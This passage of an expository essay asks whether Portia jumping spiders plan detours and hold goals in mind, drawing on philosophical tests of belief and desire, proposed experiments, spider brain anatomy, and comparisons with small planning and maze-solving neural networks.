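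A spider that compares whole routes by their outcomes would certainly have a goal representation, but the failures count against this mechanism more than any other. Most of the spiders that took the walkway when they needed it did not finish it, and others went to the edge of the water instead. The spiders could have forgotten the plan, lost interest or overlooked the missing causeway. Each explanation is believable, but once it is added, the comparison of routes no longer predicts what the spiders did. The *Trite* result is weaker evidence against the mechanism, because *Trite* is a different spider and may not plan as *Portia* does.

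Moving the start of the path would help separate these accounts. While the spider climbed down the tower, an experimenter could remove the first few centimetres of both walkways and open a new entrance to each one elsewhere on the platform. A spider that remembered only where to begin would go to the old place and then have to guess. One that remembered the prey's position, or the rest of the route, could look along the walkways and pick the entrance that still led to the right box.

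### Leaving the work to the surroundings

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for so much in the spider's brain. *Extended spider cognition* contrasts two views. On the central view, the brain uses a model of the outside world, for example to plan a route before moving. On the extended view, some of the information stays in the body or the surroundings, so the brain needs less of it. According to the paper, small predators with varied diets should rely on this especially heavily, because they need many kinds of behaviour but brain tissue is a proportionally greater burden on a small animal than on a large one.

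The paper uses a criterion called mutual manipulability to decide when something outside the brain is part of an animal's cognition. Two things belong to the same system if each can change the state of the other. A web meets this criterion because the spider can alter its threads and the threads alter what the spider senses. The glass walkway doesn't meet it, because the walkway affects where *Portia* looks but *Portia* can't change the walkway.

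The paper says that jumping spiders do not build webs, but it still counts them as candidates for extended cognition because they use silk in other ways. *Portia*, unlike most of its family, does build webs, which makes it a better candidate. This has little bearing on the detours, since the spider on the tower had no web to use. In any case, the paper accepts the evidence for route planning and working memory in *Portia*.

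*Cognition Beyond Representation* (Cheng, 2018) covers a wider range of views, grouped as situated cognition, which share the idea that cognition is more than a central nervous system computing with representations. But Cheng also discusses cases in which an animal's actions and its central representations work together to achieve a goal, so his position allows for a spider that uses both.

Cross and Jackson reply that evidence from many kinds of task does not fit the idea that *Portia* makes up for a small brain with simple rules, or with extended cognition that needs no representation. Cross later added that the spider must use its brain, not its silk, to notice an unexpected type or number of prey. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the spider stores nothing, because during the 90 seconds when the shutter was down, nothing in front of the spider recorded what had been behind the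 shutter.

The reply does not settle how much information the spider stores. On a walkway without forks, *Portia* could remember one place and rely on the glass for everything else. It would then have an internal representation but still get most of its information from its surroundings.

In *How foresight might support the behavioral flexibility of arthropods* (2019), Clint Perry and Lars Chittka propose that many arthropods have a basic form of foresight, the ability to predict the results of their own actions. They suggest that this ability originated in a problem every moving animal faces. When its view changes, the animal has to tell whether something else moved or only it did, and it can do this by predicting how its own movement will change what it sees.

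This makes it more plausible that a small brain could contain predictions. *Phidippus* used its own movement to update the direction of a fly, and its ability to turn correctly in the dark could have developed from such predictions. But an animal can predict how its view will shift during a turn from geometry alone, and only a moment ahead, while predicting that a walkway leads to a meal means looking many minutes ahead and depends on what is in the environment. An animal could do the first without the second, so *Portia*'s foresight about paths needs separate evidence.

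### Tests of belief and desire

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether an animal acts on beliefs and desires, and some are much harder to pass than others. Dennett's is among the easiest. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. A chess computer qualifies, because the best way to beat it is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules.

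*Portia* also meets this standard for representing a goal. According to Cross, when Jackson and Wilcox released a spider below a web in Queensland in 1987, they expected it to step towards the web. It wandered off instead, and they thought they had lost it until they saw it on a vine above its prey. They had in effect credited the spider with a desire for the prey but no belief about a roundabout route. Adding that belief explains the detour in hindsight, and in later experiments it also let people predict which walkway most spiders would take.

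Such predictions work equally well for a spider that compares outcomes and for one that traces a path and remembers where it starts. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett proposes the further condition that explaining behaviour by a goal is justified only if no single mechanism covers all the cases the goal explains. *Portia* reaches prey by walkways, by direct leaps, by plucking webs and by moving when the wind shakes them. It is hard to see one mechanism behind all four, though the goal of catching prey explains them all. But natural selection could have given the spider a separate routine for each, so meeting Bennett's condition makes the goal a useful summary without showing that the spider represents it.

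Heyes and Dickinson want a test that an animal can fail, and complain that people are tempted to see purposes even in a sunflower that turns towards the light. The standard they proposed in 1990 and defended in 1995 requires experimental evidence that an action comes from the combination of a belief that it causes a certain result and a desire for that result. Experimenters can test for the belief by changing what the action leads to, and for the desire by changing how much the animal values the result.

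A pigeon experiment that Heyes and Dickinson describe shows how behaviour can look purposeful without being so. The pigeon had learned to peck at a small visual signal that reliably came before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died away, so food followed the signal again, and this brought the pecking back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A bird that wanted food and knew that pecking prevented it should have kept still once that had worked.

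The most similar test that *Portia* has faced is the island problem, where it did much better than the pigeon. The spider only partly passed the test for belief. Its behaviour changed with the results of its actions, but a very simple rule would produce the same choices, and the island problem involved leaping and swimming, with no detour to plan.

Nobody has given *Portia* the equivalent test with a detour. An experimenter could build one walkway that looks complete but has a hidden barrier near the end, and another that appears to have a gap but is bridged with clear glass. After a few trials with real prey, a spider that acts on what it knows about the outcome of each route should switch to the walkway with the apparent gap and stay with it, while one that can only follow what looks unbroken should keep returning to the blocked walkway. Such training seems feasible, since *Extended spider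 cognition* reports that jumping spiders can reverse associations they have learned, but it would mean giving up the rule of one trial per spider.

José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Thinking Without Words* (2003) that animals without language can have thoughts. He also distinguishes an animal that responds to the possibilities it perceives, such as a gap narrow enough to jump, from one that chooses by considering consequences. *Portia*'s choice of walkway could fit either description. From the tower, the spider might simply see one path as leading to prey, much as it sees a gap as jumpable.

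Peter Carruthers goes further in *Invertebrate minds* (2007), arguing that navigating insects and spiders have a psychology of beliefs, desires and planning that is like ours in basic respects. In his view, beliefs and desires are separate states, so the same information about a place can serve different purposes. A bee can use what it knows about a landmark to reach food on one trip and to return to the hive on another.

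Hurley takes a middle position in *Making sense of animals*, where she argues that an animal can have reasons for acting in one setting even if it cannot carry them over to others. She calls these settings "islands of practical rationality". For the reasons to be the animal's own, they have to be coherent to some extent, and the animal has to be able to make mistakes. Hunting may be such a setting for *Portia*. The spider can reach the same prey by a causeway or a walkway, and it sometimes chooses wrongly.

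There is no evidence that *Portia* can use the same information for different purposes. *Phidippus* made detours to shelter, mates and prey, but on separate occasions and in different places. A better test would let *Portia* see prey at the end of one path and a nest at the end of the other, then hide both and alarm some of the spiders before they choose. If the alarmed spiders went to the nest and the others to the prey, they would have used the same memory of the scene for two purposes.

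None of these tests is a test of consciousness. *Planning over changes in viewpoint, reality-monitoring, and consciousness in jumping spiders?* (2026), a commentary in a recent debate on conscious vision, notes that jumping spiders use representations formed in one place when they act in another. On the theory under debate, this would mean that they have to keep track of what is real and are therefore conscious, and the commentary questions whether that follows. Earl points out that working memory is not always conscious in humans, so finding it in a spider does not show whether the spider is conscious. The same is probably true of finding a goal representation.

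### Changing the prey's value after the spider has seen it

*Portia* has never been given the most direct test of desire. In the rat version, a rat learns that one action produces one food and another action produces a different food. The experimenters then make one food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill of it, and offer both actions again without delivering either food. If the rat now avoids the action that produced the unwanted food, it must be combining what it knows about the action with how much it currently wants the result, since there is no food to react to.

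The emptied boxes already provide the last part of this design. The detour experiments lack a change in the prey's value to the spider between when it sees the prey and when it chooses a path. Cross and Jackson kept the spiders equally hungry by withholding food from all of them for seven days. They varied what was in the box, but each spider saw it before deciding. In the shutter experiment, the prey changed partway through, but the spiders saw the new prey before deciding whether to leap.

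Odour would be a quicker and better way to change the value than feeding the spider on the tower. A full meal would probably make the spider less interested in all prey, and might take so long that it forgot what it had seen. Odour influenced which prey *Evarcha* went to, and the smell of a prey species made *P. fimbriata* more attentive to the sight of that species. An experimenter could let *Portia* look at two kinds of prey in two boxes, lower a cover over the spider, empty the boxes, and fill the cover with the smell of one of the two species, chosen at random. After a minute or two, the spider would be free to climb down.

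If the smell affected which walkway the spiders took, they must have remembered which prey was at the end of which path. But the smell might remind the spider of the prey without making the prey any more attractive, so a second experiment should change the prey's value more directly. *Extended spider cognition* reports that some jumping spiders learn to avoid dangerous ants and form a search image of their prey in just one encounter. A single bad experience with one of the two prey species, after *Portia* has seen both from the tower but before it chooses a walkway, might therefore be enough to make it avoid that species.

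A negative result might not mean that the spider doesn't represent a goal. Dickinson and a colleague found that rats trained while hungry to work for sugar solution did not adjust their behaviour when they became thirsty, unless they had previously tasted the solution while thirsty. They had to learn what it was worth to them in that state. *Portia* raised in the laboratory on other prey has had no chance to learn what an *Oecobius* is worth, whether hungry or full. The test spiders would need to have eaten both species beforehand, which the experiments so far have deliberately avoided.

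With those precautions, the mechanisms should produce different behavior. A spider that remembers what lies at the end of each path should turn away from the walkway that leads to the prey it no longer wants, even if it had been facing that walkway when the cover came down. A spider that remembers only the start of its chosen path should either head for it as before or, if the bad experience has made it unwilling to hunt, not set out at all.

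## How small a planner can be: spider brains and small artificial networks

As of 2020, when Cross and colleagues reviewed the research on *Portia*, nobody had counted the neurons in any jumping spider's brain. The brain would fit on the head of a pin. The usual estimates are "tens of thousands" of neurons or about 100,000, but as far as their sources show, neither number comes from a jumping spider.

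Cross traces the lower estimate to a 1984 study by Babu and Barth of *Cupiennius salei*, a large wandering spider. It belongs to a different family from *Portia* and relies much less on sight. *Portia* could have fewer neurons because it is smaller, or more than its size suggests because so much of a jumping spider's brain handles vision.

Belikov (2026) gives the higher figure in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on how artificial agents might learn without rewards set from outside. He‌ lists "around 100k" neurons for *Portia* and about a million for a bumblebee, but cites no source. Even if the *Portia* count is right, a human brain has some 850,000 times as many neurons.

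### The parts of a jumping spider's brain

In his 2022 review, Hill describes the brain of *Phidippus* from thin sections viewed under a microscope. The nerve from each eye leads to its own neuropil, a region where nerve fibres meet and pass on signals. The principal eyes have two neuropils each, one behind the other, at the top of the brain. The neuropils of the larger secondary eyes are folded, which gives them more surface for connections.

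Signals from these secondary eyes also reach a pair of mushroom bodies. In insects, the mushroom bodies mainly process information from the antennae, but in spiders they are part of the visual system. The arcuate body, which Hill calls the central body, lies further back. *Sensory Enrichment and Deprivation During Development* describes a similar arrangement of visual regions and mushroom bodies in another jumping spider, *Marpissa muscosa*.

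The best recent map of a spider brain comes from an orb-weaver. In *A three-dimensional immunofluorescence atlas of the brain of the hackled-orb weaver spider*, Artiushin, Corver and Gordus (2026) stained the brain of *Uloborus diversus* to show which neurons use which signalling chemicals. They found layers in the arcuate body and two smaller structures nearby that earlier researchers had not described. Together, these might be the spider's equivalent of the central complex, which helps insects steer and track their heading.

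If so, the arcuate body would be a good place to look for the ability that let *Phidippus* turn towards a missing fly in the dark. But the atlas shows where the chemicals are without showing what the neurons do, and *Uloborus*, unlike *Portia*, doesn't hunt by sight.

A young *Phidippus* leaves the brood sac with a complete nervous system. Hill cites earlier work suggesting that spiders form no new neurons after this stage. As the spider grows, its central nervous system only doubles in length, while the front part of its body becomes 4 to 10 times as long. If *Portia* grows the same way, the 4-millimetre juveniles in the causeway experiment had about as many neurons as an adult.

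### Why neurons and parameters are different units

Engineers usually describe the size of an artificial network by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Most of these set the strength of a connection. A neuron has many connections, so modeling 100,000 neurons would take many more than 100,000 parameters. With a hypothetical 100 connections per neuron, even a very simple model of the brain would need 10 million.

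Artiushin and colleagues mapped acetylcholine, serotonin, dopamine and several other signalling chemicals. Some chemicals of this kind can change how a neuron responds to its other inputs, which a model with one number per connection can't capture.

Artificial networks can also reuse their parameters in ways that a brain can't. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) built a network with 32,000 parameters that solves mazes of 30 by 30 squares. It runs the same small program, with the same parameters, for every square. A brain that worked this way would need separate connections for each of the 900 squares, or 28.8 million connection strengths in total.

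How the neurons connect also matters. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) used a map of a fly's nervous system to simulate flies searching for 32 odour sources behind walls. The simulated flies reached 95% of the sources with the original wiring, but only 18% when rewired. So a neuron count alone would be weak evidence of whether a spider can plan.

### How little the walkway task demands

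A spider may need very little memory in the 2016 water experiment. Suppose the prey is in the left-hand box and the walkway to it has three segments. A spider on the tower traces the walkway back from the prey with its eyes.

| Where the spider is looking | What it needs to keep in mind |
|---|---|
| The box with the prey | The left-hand box |
| The last segment, which ends at the box | The last segment |
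| The middle segment | The middle segment |
| The first segment | The first segment |
| The point where the walkway meets the platform | The left-hand start |

Each item the spider remembers replaces the one before, so it leaves the tower remembering only which start to look for. There are only two starts, so this is one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A walkway with 30 segments would take longer to trace, but the spider would still have only one item to remember.

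Belikov infers much more from the detours, including that *Portia* has a detailed mental map of the area and understands that hidden prey still exists. Both may be true, but one bit of information would be enough to choose the correct walkway.

A branching route is harder to plan. If a path splits in two at every fork, three forks lead to 8 possible endings and ten lead to 1,024. A spider that guessed at each of ten forks would almost never reach the prey.

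Tracing back from the prey would still be easy on a plant whose branches never rejoin, because only one path leads from any twig down to the base. But the spider would have to remember which way to turn at every fork, or stop at each one and look again. With ten forks, it would need to remember ten left-or-right choices instead of one.

When branches cross and rejoin, as in a tangle of vines, there are also choices on the way back. A square grid with 10 crossings along each side has 48,620 equally short routes from one corner to the opposite corner. A brain wouldn't have to check them one by one. *Can the brain use waves to solve planning problems?* (2021) describes a simulation in which waves of activity spread out from a target across a sheet of model neurons. A patch of activity marking the current position then moved towards the source of the waves until it reached the target. On the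 grid, such a wave would need to pass each of the 100 crossings only once.

There is no evidence that a spider's brain works like this, but the simulation shows that a huge number of possible routes need not require a huge number of separate calculations.

A planner can also save effort by considering only a few important places. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022), mice crossed an arena while a robot chased them, and they avoided it in 86% of 230 runs. In simulation, a standard planning program had to sample 175,000 possible futures at each planning step to do as well. A program that considered only places where the arena changed between enclosed and open needed about 100. A spider that looked only for the next useful branch, like Hill's *Phidippus* with its secondary objectives, would save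 effort in a similar way.

### A small network that plans

The best evidence of planning in a small artificial network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban very well without giving it a model of how the game works or a procedure for planning. The network did better when it had extra time to compute before moving.

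Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that some other mechanism could produce such behaviour, so they looked inside a network of this type. They had trained it on 250 million moves, and it played on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. Each of its three layers kept 32 numbers for every square, for a total of 6,144 across the layers.

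The researchers first used probes, simple programs trained to predict specific information from a network's internal numbers. One kind of probe predicted whether the player would next step onto a given square and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would next push a box off that square and in which direction. Both did far better than similar probes that were given only the board. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

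The network built these paths in stages, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, much as a spider might trace a walkway back from its prey. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves, the predicted paths became more accurate. In some examples, the network first planned a short path that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's plans. They built puzzles with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They changed its internal numbers to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The table compares how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route with how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

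| Change to the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, guided by the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, guided by the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the paths to choose its moves. The evidence that it compares plans by their consequences is weaker, because it rests mainly on individual examples. Even so, the network forms a route before acting and follows a different one when researchers change its internal state, and no experiment on *Portia* has shown anything comparable.

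### Solving mazes with very few parameters

Maze-solving networks have become much smaller since 2025. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers and 7 million parameters. It solves a puzzle by running the same layers repeatedly to improve its answer. It outperformed an earlier 27-million-parameter design on a set of puzzles that included Sudoku and mazes.

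The model's published score on a set of difficult 30-by-30 mazes was 85.3%. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), the same design reached 94.5% after researchers corrected a fault in the training examples. Many of the mazes have several equally short solutions, and the test accepts only the one that a particular tie-breaking rule selects. The original training method rotated and reflected mazes along with their solutions, so the solutions no longer always followed the rule. When the researchers trained the model on those examples, it scored 11.7%, compared with 84.6% without the rotated and reflected mazes.

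The model may still have been good at finding its way despite the low score, if many of the paths it drew were just as short as the expected ones. A test can also overstate ability, because a solver that never compares routes can get a perfect score.

Salvatori and colleagues avoided the problem of ties by using mazes with only one correct path. Their network of 32,000 parameters solved 99.9% of them in one run, and all of them when it made 64 attempts and selected the one with the highest confidence. The network could be so small partly because the researchers had built in the layout of each maze, so that every open square exchanged messages only with the open squares next to it.

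Another type of network of about the same size solved 18.6% of the mazes without this built-in layout and 99.4% with it. *Portia* has to work out for itself which surfaces connect, and that may be harder than then finding the route.

High accuracy doesn't show how the network finds the path. A person can solve a maze without loops by shading every dead end, then every square that becomes a dead end as a result, until only the correct path is left. Each step requires looking only at a square and its neighbours. The network might have learned something similar, or it might search for routes. To find out, researchers would have to examine its internal workings, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player.

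### When planning beats a simpler rule

In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent gains by planning. Their simulated agents walked from home to food once a day on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Barriers filled 30% of the grid, and about a tenth of them moved overnight. At each step, the agent had a 2% chance of ending up in the wrong place.

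Some agents could smell which moves would bring them closer to the food. The planner had no sense of smell, but it remembered what it had seen, made a map and looked for a route. Each agent had a backup method for when it got stuck or its first method ran out of time.

| Main method | Backup method | Average steps to food | Steps on a typical day (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the smell | Move at random without turning back | 200 | 37 |
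| Follow the smell | Go to the least-visited square | 99 | 33 |
| Repeat the previous day's path | Go to the least-visited square | 209 | 155 |
| Remember, map and plan | Go to the least-visited square | 80 | 35 |
| Plan with a complete, correct map | None | 15.5 | 14 |

The planner typically did no better than an agent that followed smell and explored when it got stuck. Its average trip was shorter because it avoided some of the very long ones. On larger grids, without movement errors, it was up to 30 times as efficient as the smell-follower that moved at random when stuck. As errors became more common, the planner lost track of where it was, and eventually the smell-follower did better.

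A *Portia* that relied on a record of its own movements would face the same difficulty in the forest, though not on a glass walkway. The simulated planner needed far more memory than the walkway task does, with about 500 stored observations by its twentieth day. Madani and colleagues also ignored the energy used in computing, which a real spider has to get from food.

Some animals and machines get round obstacles without any plan. In the fly simulation, a comparison program reached all 32 odour sources. It knew where the odours were, walked straight towards the nearest one and slid along any wall in its way. Frogs will go round a fence 10 centimetres wide to reach a worm, but at first they push repeatedly against one 20 centimetres wide. *Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (2016) explains this as the sum of an attraction towards the prey and a repulsion from the fence. At a narrow fence,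 the attraction reaches past the ends and draws the frog round.

A rule like the frog's would not get *Portia* to the correct walkway in the water experiment, because the boxes no longer held prey to attract the spider.

### Looking inside a spider

The artificial networks make it harder to argue that *Portia*'s brain is too small to plan. Cross and colleagues suggest that a spider's brain can't use loops through huge populations of neurons, as a primate's does, and so must depend more on connections between individual neurons. In the Sokoban network, loops support planning with only a few thousand stored numbers. But that network had millions of practice moves and received a tidy description of the board, so we can't infer from its success how an untrained spider finds its way across a real scene.

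To learn that, researchers would need to record from the spider's brain. This is difficult because jumping spiders move their legs partly by fluid pressure, so opening the body for an electrode can be fatal. *Researchers record sight neurons in jumping spider brain* (2014) reports the first recordings from visual neurons in a jumping spider, *Phidippus audax*. The team made a tiny hole that sealed itself around a hair-thin tungsten electrode. They recorded responses to what the spider saw but did not record the memory of a route.

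Experimenters could make a similar recording from *Portia* while it looked at two walkways, and continue after they hid the scene. If the activity still predicted which walkway the spider would choose, whichever way it faced, the spider would probably be storing its destination. If the activity also reflected the kind of prey at the end of the walkway, that would suggest the spider was storing the outcome as well.

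The researchers would then have to change that activity and see whether the spider took the other walkway, as Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban player's activity to send it along the longer route. This could help distinguish the four mechanisms that might produce a detour. For a full test, the spider would have to climb down the tower and cross the platform with the electrode still in its brain.
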